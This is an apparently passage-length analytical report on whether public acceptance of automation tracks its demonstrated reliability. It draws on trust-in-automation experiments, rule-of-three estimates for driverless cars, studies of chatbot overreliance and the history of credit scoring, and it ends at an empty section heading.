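# Does Public Acceptance of Automation Follow Its Demonstrated Reliability or Run Ahead of It?

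## What acceptance and reliability mean and how to compare them

Automation is the use of machines for work that people would otherwise do themselves, such as sorting information, making decisions or steering vehicles. Over several decades it has spread through banks, shops, cars and homes, and there are two common accounts of why the public accepted it. One is that people use a machine because it has proved reliable. The other is that they take it up because it is cheap, convenient or unavoidable, and solid evidence about its failures arrives afterwards.

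We can use four systems to test whether public acceptance runs ahead of reliability. Credit scoring reduces a borrower's financial history to a number that predicts repayment. Self-checkout has shoppers scan and pay for their own goods. Driver assistance helps with steering and speed while a person stays responsible for the car. Chatbots answer questions and write text in ordinary language. By contrast, the public may have held back from automatic lifts and driverless taxis for longer than their records warranted.

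The comparison is harder than it looks, because "acceptance" and "reliability" each cover several quantities that can move apart.

### Use, stated trust and reliance

Use is the number of people who operate a system or are subject to it, and how often, whether or not they chose it. Stated trust is how much people say in surveys that they trust or approve of the system. Reliance is acting on its output without checking it. A shopper who dislikes self-checkout but has to use it because every staffed till is closed adds to use, while her stated trust stays low. This is forced use, meaning use by someone with no practical alternative. A student may tell a pollster that chatbots are untrustworthy, then rely on one by handing in its paragraph unread. A driver who praises lane-keeping but leaves it switched off shows stated trust without use.

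Psychologists have long distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of the research, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

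People's stated trust in artificial intelligence can be higher or lower than their behaviour suggests. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes people who say they trust a system but don't use it, and others who call AI untrustworthy but change their judgements on its advice. In one cross-cultural study it cites, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their minds to a similar degree after hearing from either.

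Many surveys also mix questions about trust with questions about how capable the system is, so a single score blends an attitude with an estimate of performance. People may also withhold trust on moral grounds. Everett and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons, which might outperform soldiers on some measures but still draw strong disapproval, largely because people see them as less moral. A low trust score is therefore weak evidence that people underrate a system's reliability.

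Use is also ambiguous because the person who chooses a system is often not the person who operates it or suffers when it fails.

| System | Who chooses it | Who operates or rides in it | Who bears its failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | The lender | The lender's staff and software | The lender and the applicant |
| Self-checkout | The shop | The shopper | The shop, and shoppers whom staff wrongly suspect |
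| Driver assistance | The car's buyer | The driver | The driver, passengers and other road users |
| Chatbots | The user, or an employer or school | The user | The user and anyone who acts on the answer |
| Automatic lifts | The building's owner | The passenger | The passenger |
| Driverless taxis | The operating company, with a regulator's permission | The passenger | The passenger and other road users |

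A bank that adopts credit scores shows that it accepts them, but this shows very little about whether applicants do. Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 paper supplied much of the field's vocabulary, define "use" as operators voluntarily switching automation on and off. They call it "abuse" when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result. Under their narrow definition of use, much everyday automation would hardly qualify.

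### Demonstrated reliability and calibration

A system's demonstrated reliability is the failure rate that the evidence available at a given date could support. It can differ widely from the true failure rate, which nobody observes directly. An excellent machine may not have been tested enough to show it, and a poor one may have a clean record because few people have tried it or because nobody has counted its failures.

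A reliability rate applies to a particular failure mode, or way the system can go wrong, such as a self-checkout missing a scan or a chatbot inventing a citation. A good rate for one mode has little bearing on another, and some modes are easier to notice than others. A fatal crash brings the police, but a missed scan is easy to overlook because the item never appears on the receipt. A lender that rejects an applicant who would have repaid never finds out, because no loan was made.

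Calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See draw it as a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, points above it are overtrust, and points below it are distrust. Lee and See also say that trust has good resolution if it changes about as much as capability does, and high specificity if it is tied to particular functions. Someone who trusts a chatbot equally to correct spelling and to find legal precedents may have a sensible average level of trust and still trust it far too much to find precedents.

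Poor calibration leads to two kinds of error in behaviour, whose standard names, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance, which shows up as failures to monitor the machine and as biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See cite the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

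Disuse often has an understandable cause. Suppose an alarm detects 99 per cent of real faults and sounds wrongly on only one per cent of normal readings, and one reading in 10,000 is a real fault. In 10,000 readings, it will sound about 100 times in error and about once for a real fault. Operators who learn to ignore it are responding to their experience that nearly all its alarms are false. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is. Because people can come to distrust even an accurate detector, a count of how many people reject a machine has to be considered alongside their experience of working with it.

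### Does use show consent to a risk?

In a 1969 article in *Science*, Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, built a method on the idea that if people keep using something dangerous, they consider the danger worth it. He assumed that national accident records reveal consistent patterns in the deaths that society tolerates from technology, and that those patterns last long enough to support predictions. From the records, he found that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also found that the acceptable risk seemed to rise with about the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make the acceptable risk about eight times greater.

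Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and could not reproduce his results. Starr had relied partly on miners, whose accident rates rose with roughly the cube of their wages. But a miner's wage mostly pays for the work and only partly for the danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted two dollars an hour as pay for basic services, the relationship became nearly linear. For Starr's voluntary activities, they found that risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8. His curve for involuntary risks rested on four points, one of which, natural hazards, had no benefit figure; the other three gave something like a sixth power. The refitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risks crossed, which left the factor of 1,000 looking speculative. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control over a risk plays an important part in its acceptance. They disputed Starr's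 numbers, and noted that he had hedged them himself.

Otway and Cohen's comment on cars bears most directly on automation. Starr observed that car travel became nearly universal as its risk fell towards the level of death from disease, and he took this as society's true judgement of acceptable risk. Otway and Cohen replied that real disposable income grew about fourfold while participation grew about sevenfold. Perhaps people bought cars because they could at last afford them. Accident statistics also measure actual risk, while people decide based on the risk they perceive, often with poor information. If acceptance followed reliability, we would expect use to rise as failures fell, but falling prices would produce the same pattern.

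In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The respondents generally thought current risks were too high, and the risks they perceived bore little systematic relation to the benefits they perceived. The level of risk they said they would accept did rise with perceived benefit, so they shared Starr's intuition that larger benefits justify larger risks, but they did not think existing risks followed that pattern. Qualities of a risk other than its size also helped to predict what they would tolerate.

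The survey drew on a narrow sample of 76 members of one organisation, and respondents could ask for less risk without giving anything up, whereas Starr's records came from decisions people had really made. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with treating use as consent. People can live with a technology for years while thinking it more dangerous than it should be. Their use shows that they preferred the technology, with its benefits and risks, to the alternatives they had, given what they knew. A lender's use of a scoring system does not show even that preference among the applicants it scores.

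### What a clean record can prove

When failures are rare, people could have learned little about a machine's reliability from a small number of trials. The usual margin of error for a failure rate is calculated from the failures observed. If there were none, the estimated rate and the margin are both zero, which would mean that ten trials without a failure prove a machine perfect.

We can estimate an upper bound on the failure rate even when no failures have occurred. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 per cent upper bound, so any higher failure rate would produce n straight successes less than one time in twenty. It is called the rule of three, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback describe it as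 very accurate for large n in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. A surgeon with 300 such operations can rule out a death rate much above 1 per cent, but not a rate of 1 per cent.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles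 an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet had by then driven some 1.3 million miles, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a rate as high as about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, some two hundred times the human rate.

The target of 275 million miles is also the most lenient test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would be expected to cause three deaths over that distance, and would have only a 5 per cent chance of causing none. The cars would need to be about 13 times safer than people to have a four-in-five chance of causing no deaths. A single death raises the required distance to roughly 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore also consider two harder questions. Measuring a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent takes 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires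 about 96 deaths. Showing that cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with a reasonable chance of detecting the difference, takes about 11 billion miles.

The confidence level is a choice, and the car industry sometimes uses 50 per cent when it tests components. At that level, the distance required without a death falls to about 64 million miles, still far more than any test fleet of 2016 could drive. Less severe failures take far fewer miles to study. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury is enough to show that cars match the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash is enough for reported crashes. A hundred cars could cover either distance in a month or two.

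All these figures rest on assumptions. The rule of three treats the trials as independent, with the same chance of failure each time. A fleet that drives mostly on dry, wide roads provides little evidence of how safely it drives in snow. A company that rewrites its software every few weeks is arguably testing a new system each time, and a strict observer would restart the count. The human benchmark also changes over time. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

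### Some use has to come before the evidence

When failures are this rare, requiring proof before any public use would amount to a ban. Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road driving with simulation, accelerated testing and staged scenarios, but doubt that even these can establish safety before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), written for a general reader, likewise says it may be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the roads. A larger fleet would produce evidence faster but put more people at risk. Ten thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks, while exposing a hundred times as many people on any given day as a fleet of 100.

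Using a technology before its reliability is proven is therefore not necessarily reckless. Suppose driverless cars really are 20 per cent safer. Over the 11 billion miles needed to show it, they would kill about 99 people, while human drivers would have killed about 124. Delay would then lead to more deaths. If the cars are worse, they would kill more people than human drivers over the same miles, and nobody knows beforehand which case holds. We can, however, judge beforehand how much the cars are used, how quickly that use grows, and who is put at risk. Pilot studies keep the amount of use small, and Kalra and Paddock want rules that regulators revise on a schedule as the results come in. The industry also has a commercial reason to be patient, since RAND warns that public anger at a crash by an immature car could stop the whole industry.

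This defence covers only rare failures. If a checkout misses one item in a hundred, a shop would need to check about 9,600 items to measure that rate to within 20 per cent, by the same formula that produced the figure of 8.8 billion miles. A busy supermarket could do that in days. If nobody knows the rate ten years later, either nobody counted or whoever counted kept the figures private.

For each system, this report looks at how many people used it at each date and what a careful observer could have known about its failures from the evidence published by then. It then compares the failure rate which that evidence supports with that of the alternative, such as a loan officer, a cashier or a human driver. Acceptance follows reliability if use grows after the evidence becomes good enough to favour the machine, runs ahead if use grows before that, and lags if people still refuse the machine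 after the evidence favours it. If a record gives the number of users but no count of failures, the reliability at that date is unknown, even if the system seemed to be working well.

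## How trust responds to errors in experiments

For acceptance to follow reliability, people have to notice a machine's failures and adjust their trust to match. In an experiment, unlike in everyday use, the researcher sets the failure rate, controls which failures people see, and can ask them after every use how much they trust the machine.

### Faults in a simulated dairy

Much of the early evidence comes from a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant. In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray asked participants to run two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. They completed 60 trials over three days, including ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40 a pump stopped responding accurately. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) report in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*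 that trust rose mildly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

Lee and Moray modelled trust after each trial from the trust rating after the previous one, the plant's output, and whether a fault had occurred. Because earlier trust carries forward, one fault can keep trust low after the pump has recovered. John Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments on a plant of this kind, in which the effects of faults did spread over several trials. Trust, operators' confidence in their own manual control, and their individual leanings together accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in use of the automatic controllers. Operators also checked controllers more often when they distrusted them. This makes trust harder to calibrate, because people who trust a machine check it less and so have fewer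 chances to see it fail.

In 1996 Muir and Moray published experiments that varied a pump's accuracy separately from its display's accuracy. The pump either delivered the requested flow, was off by a constant amount, or was off by a randomly varying amount. The display had the same three versions, which made nine combinations. The operators, six male engineering students, trusted an accurate pump most and a randomly wrong one least, and ranked the displays in the same order.

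Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan. The analysis left out three whose plants crashed. The constant pump error was 10 per cent, and the random one usually stayed within a few per cent. Operators pasteurised about 91 per cent of the milk with the constant error and 95 per cent with the random one. The pump errors had no clear overall effect on trust, but the display did. Trust averaged 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with an erratic one. Nine people are too few to show that the pump errors had no effect, but the result fits the idea that trust responds to the signs of error people can see, which may be a poor guide to how well the machine is working.

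Muir and Moray also found that early trust depended most on faith, meaning the operator's expectation that the pump would cope with conditions they had not yet met. That would put trust ahead of the evidence from the start. In Jieun Lee's replication, early trust depended more on whether operators felt they could count on the pump to do its job. Operators used the automatic pump 12 per cent of the time in the original study and 64 per cent in the replication. Jieun Lee suggests that people having grown used to automation in the intervening decades explains the increase. However, in a further run, 12 engineering students used the automatic pump only 27 per cent of the time. In the first replication, three operators used only manual control and three used only the automatic pump, so a few individuals could have changed the average a lot.

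The studies also differ on whether trust recovers fully. Jieun Lee reports that Lee and Moray's operators regained some but not all of their trust even while a fault continued. In a later driving simulator study that the thesis cites, trust dipped only right after the car asked the driver to take over, then kept growing as the car drove without errors.

### Small gains and larger losses

Yang and her co-authors wanted to measure how each success or failure of an automated aid affected people's trust in it. They showed 150 pictures, for two seconds each, to 75 adults with an average age of 23. The participants then completed 40 trials in which they picked which of two pictures they had seen before. After their first answer, the aid recommended one of the pictures, and they could change their minds. The screen told them whether their final answer was right, which also revealed whether the aid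 had been right. They then rated their trust in the aid on a slider from 0 (none) to 100 (complete). The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. These figures suggest that, on average, it took nearly three correct recommendations to make up for one wrong one. An aid that was right about 73 per cent of the time would have left trust roughly unchanged. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 for the 70 per cent aid, 74 for the 80 per cent aid and 82 for the 90 per cent aid. The size of each adjustment did not depend on the aid's overall reliability, so people trusted the worse aids less because they saw them fail more often.

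This is close to the account in which acceptance follows reliability, but the conditions were favourable because participants learned of every error within seconds. Even so, they lost less trust when the aid's mistake did no harm. When they had first chosen the right picture, their trust fell by 5.0 points if wrong advice led them to switch to the wrong one, but by only 3.7 if they kept their own answer. Correct advice also raised trust more among people whose first answer was wrong than among those whose first answer was right.

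### Failures that nobody notices

In the experiments above, people mostly learned about a failure soon after it happened. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested whether people would find failures themselves. In a simplified cockpit on a computer screen, 24 adults steered a target with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while automation watched four gauges and was supposed to correct any fault. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key before it corrected itself. The researchers had warned everyone that the automation was not completely reliable.

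In each ten-minute block, the automation caught either 14 or 9 of 16 faults. This number stayed constant for some participants and alternated from block to block for the others. The alternating group soon caught more than 80 per cent of the faults that the automation missed, while the constant group's rate stayed low. Both groups had done well when they watched the gauges without automation. In the constant group, people whose automation missed seven faults per block were no better at detecting them than people whose automation missed two. When the researchers switched off the automation for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

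Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people. After about 20 minutes, the group whose automation had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of the faults that the automation missed. People with two other jobs to do stopped looking at a machine that always behaved the same way, even one that missed nearly half of the faults. When watching the gauges was the only task, however, people caught the missed faults very efficiently regardless of the automation's reliability, which suggests that competition for attention mattered more than general carelessness.

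Experience does not seem to cure complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that both novices and experts become complacent and that simple practice does not overcome it. Repeated use may even reduce what people know about a machine. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, describe a study in which 15 drivers read about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, in the owner's manual and then used it on ten drives along one route over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, and limitations they never met on the road disappeared from their understanding of the system. Walker and colleagues therefore argue for measuring experience by the range of situations a driver has met, not by time or distance.

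### Aversion and appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion*, a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, reported five experiments in which participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's future forecasts or a person's. Before choosing, they watched the model make forecasts, or the person, or both, or neither. Those who had watched the model were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

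In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked participants to make an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise their answer. Participants moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people who made forecasts for a living.

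Both results can hold because the participants knew different things. Logg, Minson and Moore's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, so they relied on a general expectation that algorithms are good at estimating numbers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's participants had seen their algorithm make mistakes. The measures also differ, because someone taking advice can move partway towards it, while someone choosing a forecaster must accept or reject all of its forecasts. A person could plausibly favour an algorithm at first, follow its advice for a while, and drop it after a few bad forecasts.

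People can form this early trust from a description alone. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, gave 270 Americans a written scenario about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that helped to choose a phone plan, or a medical diagnosis app. For all three, participants trusted the system much more if the scenario described it as performing well. Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system. But the products were imaginary, and participants never had to rely on them.

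Algorithm aversion complicates the idea that people calibrate their trust well when they see errors. The participants who stopped using the model had accurate information about its mistakes and still chose a worse forecaster. Showing people a system's errors without comparing it to the alternative can make them trust it too little. The alternative's errors may be just as common but harder to see, as when a person makes the same forecasts and no one tracks their accuracy.

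### Fluent answers from language models

Chatbot users often cannot tell when the chatbot has made an error, because a false answer can be as fluent as a true one and checking it takes knowledge or time they may not have. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely it was that a language model's answers were correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect how confident the model was, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

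*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people that tested reliance more directly. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. In an earlier experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" in the system's responses made participants agree with it less often and answer more accurately, though some still accepted wrong answers.

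Wording can therefore raise or lower trust while accuracy stays the same. In the dairy, a fault appeared as a separate event on a screen. With a model's answer, users often have only the answer itself to judge by at first, and its style does not depend much on whether it is true. Hedged wording helps only if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. Better models would not necessarily solve the problem, since users who meet fewer errors may also check less, as the cockpit participants did.

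### An illustrative model of trust

A simple model shows how much it matters whether people notice failures. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and not a fit to any experiment. Let T be a person's trust, from 0 to 1. After each perceived success, T rises by a(1 − T), a fixed fraction of the distance left to full trust. After each perceived failure, it falls by bT, a fixed fraction of current trust. Let q be the share of uses that the person perceives as successes. The average change per use is then

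qa(1 − T) − (1 − q)bT.

Trust stops drifting when this equals zero, which happens at

T = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

Suppose a is 0.05 and b is 0.3, so that each success closes 5 per cent of the gap to full trust and each failure removes 30 per cent of existing trust. If the machine is 90 per cent reliable and the person notices every failure, trust settles around 0.60. If the person notices only one failure in ten, 99 per cent of uses seem to succeed, and trust settles around 0.94 even though the machine is still 90 per cent reliable.

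| True reliability | Failures noticed | Perceived successes | Trust settles near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | All | 90% | 0.60 |
| 95% | All | 95% | 0.76 |
| 99% | All | 99% | 0.94 |
| 90% | One in ten | 99% | 0.94 |

A person who notices only one failure in ten cannot distinguish a machine that is 90 per cent reliable from one that is 99 per cent reliable and whose failures are all visible. A machine that visibly fails one time in 20 earns less trust than one that fails one time in ten, mostly unnoticed. A noticed failure would cut trust from 0.94 to 0.66, but only temporarily, because about 35 successes in a row would restore it and noticed failures come only about once in a hundred uses.

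The value of b is higher than Yang and colleagues' data suggest. If their average changes in trust apply at a trust level of about 0.7, a is about 0.05 and b only about 0.06. With those values, the model settles at 0.66, 0.77 and 0.88 for aids that are 70, 80 and 90 per cent reliable. Their participants' trust ended in the same order but slightly lower, at 0.57, 0.74 and 0.82. With the lower b, hiding nine failures out of ten from users of the 90 per cent aid would raise trust from 0.88 to 0.99. Hiding failures raises trust with either value of b, but the size of the increase depends heavily on how much trust people lose after a failure.

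The model also assumes that people notice a fixed share of failures. John Lee found that operators check automation more often when they distrust it, which suggests that they would notice a smaller share of failures as their trust rose, and that this would raise their trust further. The model treats all failures as equally bad, although a fatal crash is clearly worse than a misspelt word.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

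Most of these experiments were short and used machines with error rates from 10 per cent to over 40 per cent. The rates were high because a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses would almost never occur in a session of 40 trials. The 40 trials in Yang and colleagues' experiment took laboratory participants under nine minutes on average. Such a study can measure the first reaction to an error but not what happens to trust after years with a machine that has never visibly failed. Road studies of driver attention come closer to that situation.

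The participants also had little to lose. Jieun Lee points out that the students running the simulated plant knew that nobody could get hurt and that their performance would bring no penalty or bonus, and some made little effort to understand how the plant worked. In ordinary life, people hear about machines from advertisements, friends and the news, and sometimes have to use them, but experimenters usually remove these influences to isolate the effect of errors. They also choose what counts as an error and usually know when one has happened. The person who sees the error in an experiment is usually the person it affects, and none of these studies tested how much people trust a machine whose failures affect someone else.

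### Predictions for systems in use

If the laboratory results carry over, trust should follow reliability most closely where users see errors soon and are harmed by them directly. A driver whose lane-keeping system lets the car drift towards the verge on the daily commute should learn quickly not to rely on it there. Trust should gradually rise where errors are rare, delayed or fall on other people. A lender may wait months to learn that a borrower has stopped paying, and a student may never find out that a chatbot invented a citation.

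The same mechanism can also make trust too low. Someone who has never ridden in a driverless taxi will hear about a crash but not about the thousands of uneventful trips that day, so most of what that person hears about the taxis will be failures. Steadily rising trust despite frequent, obvious errors would count against this account, but rising use would not, because some of that use may be forced.

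## Credit scoring: adopted by lenders, applied to everyone else

Credit scoring has the longest record of the four systems and probably the widest gap between the people who chose it and the people it affects. For decades, borrowers could not see their own scores.

### How a score works and how it can fail

To build a credit score, statisticians take a large group of past borrowers and compare those who repaid with those who did not. They look for traits recorded at the time of lending that differed between the two groups, such as missed payments, the amount already owed or the length of the credit history. They weight each trait by how well it separates good loans from bad ones. A new applicant's score is the sum of the weights for their traits, and the lender picks a cut-off below which it refuses the loan, charges more or examines the application more closely.

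Scorecards commonly use a scale on which a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. As an invented example, suppose borrowers who score 620 repay at odds of 10 to 1 and every additional 20 points doubles those odds. The last column of the table shows what happens if a recession doubles everyone's odds of default.

| Score | Odds of repaying | Default rate | Default rate in the recession |
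|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 10 to 1 | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 660 | 40 to 1 | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 700 | 160 to 1 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

In the recession, borrowers who score 700 still default least and those who score 620 default most, so the score ranks them correctly. But actual default rates are about twice the predicted rates, so a lender that set its interest rates by the predictions will lose money.

Lenders often use the Gini coefficient to measure how well a score ranks borrowers, from 0 for guesswork to 100 for a perfect ordering. With a Gini of 60, there is an 80 per cent chance that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who defaulted. A score can also be wrong because the credit file behind it contains errors, such as another person's debts. And it may work worse for some groups than for others, either because it ranks their members less well or because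 the same score corresponds to a different default rate.

Even a credit score that ranks applicants well can lead a lender to reject mostly people who would have repaid. The San Francisco Fed's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003) includes a hypothetical example by Calvin Bradford, a fair-lending consultant. Of 100,000 applicants, 3,000 will default, and all 3,000 score below 620, which is a better result than any real score could achieve. But 30,000 applicants score below 620, so a lender that uses it as a cut-off turns away 27,000 people who would have repaid. Bradford then supposes that the 30,000 include all 10,000 minority applicants and 20,000 of the 90,000 white applicants. The lender now turns away 90 per cent of the minority applicants and 20 per cent of the white applicants even though they would have repaid. He called the example extreme, but said that real cut-offs in mainstream mortgage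 lending came close to its ratio of nine good applicants rejected for each bad one.

The lender in this example may still be protecting its profits. If a repaid loan earns g and a default costs l, lending is profitable only when the probability of default is below g/(g + l). With a gain of $3,000 and a loss of $40,000, also invented figures, the break-even rate is about 7 per cent, so lending to a group in which 10 per cent default loses money. The lender avoids 3,000 defaults, but 27,000 people who would have repaid go without a loan or borrow elsewhere at a higher price.

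### From one lender's customers to a national score

The method predates the computers that made it cheap to use. Durand (1941), in *Application of the Method of Discriminant Functions*, analysed samples of good and bad instalment loans with a technique that finds the weighted sum of traits that best separates two groups. He also devised an "efficiency index" to help turn a borrower's traits into a measure of risk, according to *Where Did Credit Scores Come From?*, a history on Credit.com. His samples, like those behind modern scores, left out applicants whom lenders had rejected.

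In 1956 William Fair and Earl Isaac founded the company now known as FICO, and by the end of the decade it was selling scorecards to lenders. Each scorecard was built for a single business because, as Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022) explains, a model that worked for a bank would not work for a department store, whose customers were different. This limited sales, but because the scorecard came from the lender's own past loans, the lender had direct evidence about the people it was going to score, while outsiders saw almost none of it.

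In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex and marital status, and Congress soon added race, age and other grounds. The Federal Reserve's rules under the act let lenders use an applicant's age in a scoring system if the system was "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". They could not mark older people down for their age. To qualify, a lender had to base the system on real creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, validate it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it from time to time. Few of the systems in this comparison have faced such an explicit test of reliability so early. But lenders kept the proof in their own files, and the test covered a lender's applicants as a whole, so a system could pass and still predict poorly for a small group among them.

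In 1989 FICO released a general-purpose score that any lender could buy. It drew on the files of the national credit bureaus, the companies that collect people's borrowing records. Lenders were slow to adopt it. Sally Taylor, then a product manager at FICO, told Marketplace that she spent many lunches explaining the idea to mortgage brokers.

The mortgage industry came to accept credit scoring largely because of Freddie Mac. Freddie Mac and its larger counterpart, Fannie Mae, are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and sell them to investors in bundles, so most American mortgage lenders pay close attention to what they want. American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring* recounts that in July 1995 Freddie Mac asked lenders to add credit scores to their usual review of applicants' credit histories and to look hardest at applicants with poor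 scores. It suggested a basic review for scores above 660 and a cautious one for scores below 620. That year it also introduced Loan Prospector, a program that weighed credit history together with other facts about the borrower and the loan, and it soon expected the program to handle half of all the loans it bought.

Lenders were formally free to refuse credit scores. American Banker's *Credit Scoring's Uses Expand as It Gains Acceptance*, written the year after the letter, cites a Freddie Mac director who said that the company did not require scores and probably would not have to, because lenders would see the benefits. According to Marketplace's history, however, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac decided in 1995 that every mortgage application would need a FICO score. The American Banker article is probably more accurate about the formal rule, and Marketplace's history about its practical effect,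 since a lender that ignored the preferences of its main buyers would have found its loans harder to sell.

Freddie Mac had good evidence that the scores could rank mortgage borrowers. In the early 1990s, its researchers compared scores with the performance of actual mortgages and found that general-purpose scores predicted which loans would fail, even though FICO had not designed them for mortgages. In July 1996, four Federal Reserve economists, Robert Avery, Raphael Bostic, Paul Calem and Glenn Canner, also found in *Credit Risk, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Home Mortgages* that borrowers with lower scores fell behind on their mortgages more often, across different kinds of loan. On ranking, then, lenders did not run ahead of the evidence, and Freddie Mac's letter came 54 years after Durand's study.

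There was much less evidence about how scores worked for different groups. Ann Schnare, a senior vice president at Freddie Mac, told American Banker that concerns about consumers had "largely been resolved" and that Loan Prospector was equally predictive whatever the borrower's race or income. Outsiders could not easily check this because credit bureaus did not record race, and the law generally stopped lenders from asking about it except on mortgage applications.

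### The first full test across groups

The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), which Congress ordered in 2003, tested two commercial credit scores and one developed by the Board's staff. The staff matched the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people with personal details held by the Social Security Administration, which nobody had done before for a national sample. They compared the same people's records from June 2003 and December 2004 to see who had fallen seriously behind on payments in between.

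Schnare was right about ranking, since in every group the staff examined, people with higher scores were less likely to fall seriously behind. But on average the scores understated the risk for Black borrowers, single people and residents of low-income areas, who fell behind more often than others with similar scores. They overstated it for Asian borrowers, married people and recent immigrants, who fell behind less often.

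Many critics of scoring would have expected the opposite error for black borrowers. The staff also rebuilt their model using borrowers of a single race, to test whether any trait stood in for race, and the scores hardly changed. They did find that length of credit history partly stood in for age, which helps explain why recent immigrants, whose American files are short, scored lower than their repayment justified.

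These findings don't settle whether lenders treated the groups fairly. The staff had no data on wealth or job histories, and someone with no savings is more likely to miss payments after losing a job. Black borrowers also appeared to pay somewhat higher interest on car and instalment loans than white borrowers with similar scores, and higher payments are harder to make.

This evidence came 12 years after Freddie Mac's letter. The Board also tried to measure how much scoring had widened access to credit. It concluded that scoring had probably helped but found little direct evidence, partly because lenders had been using scores for so long that few lenders without them were left for comparison.

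### Scores against loan officers

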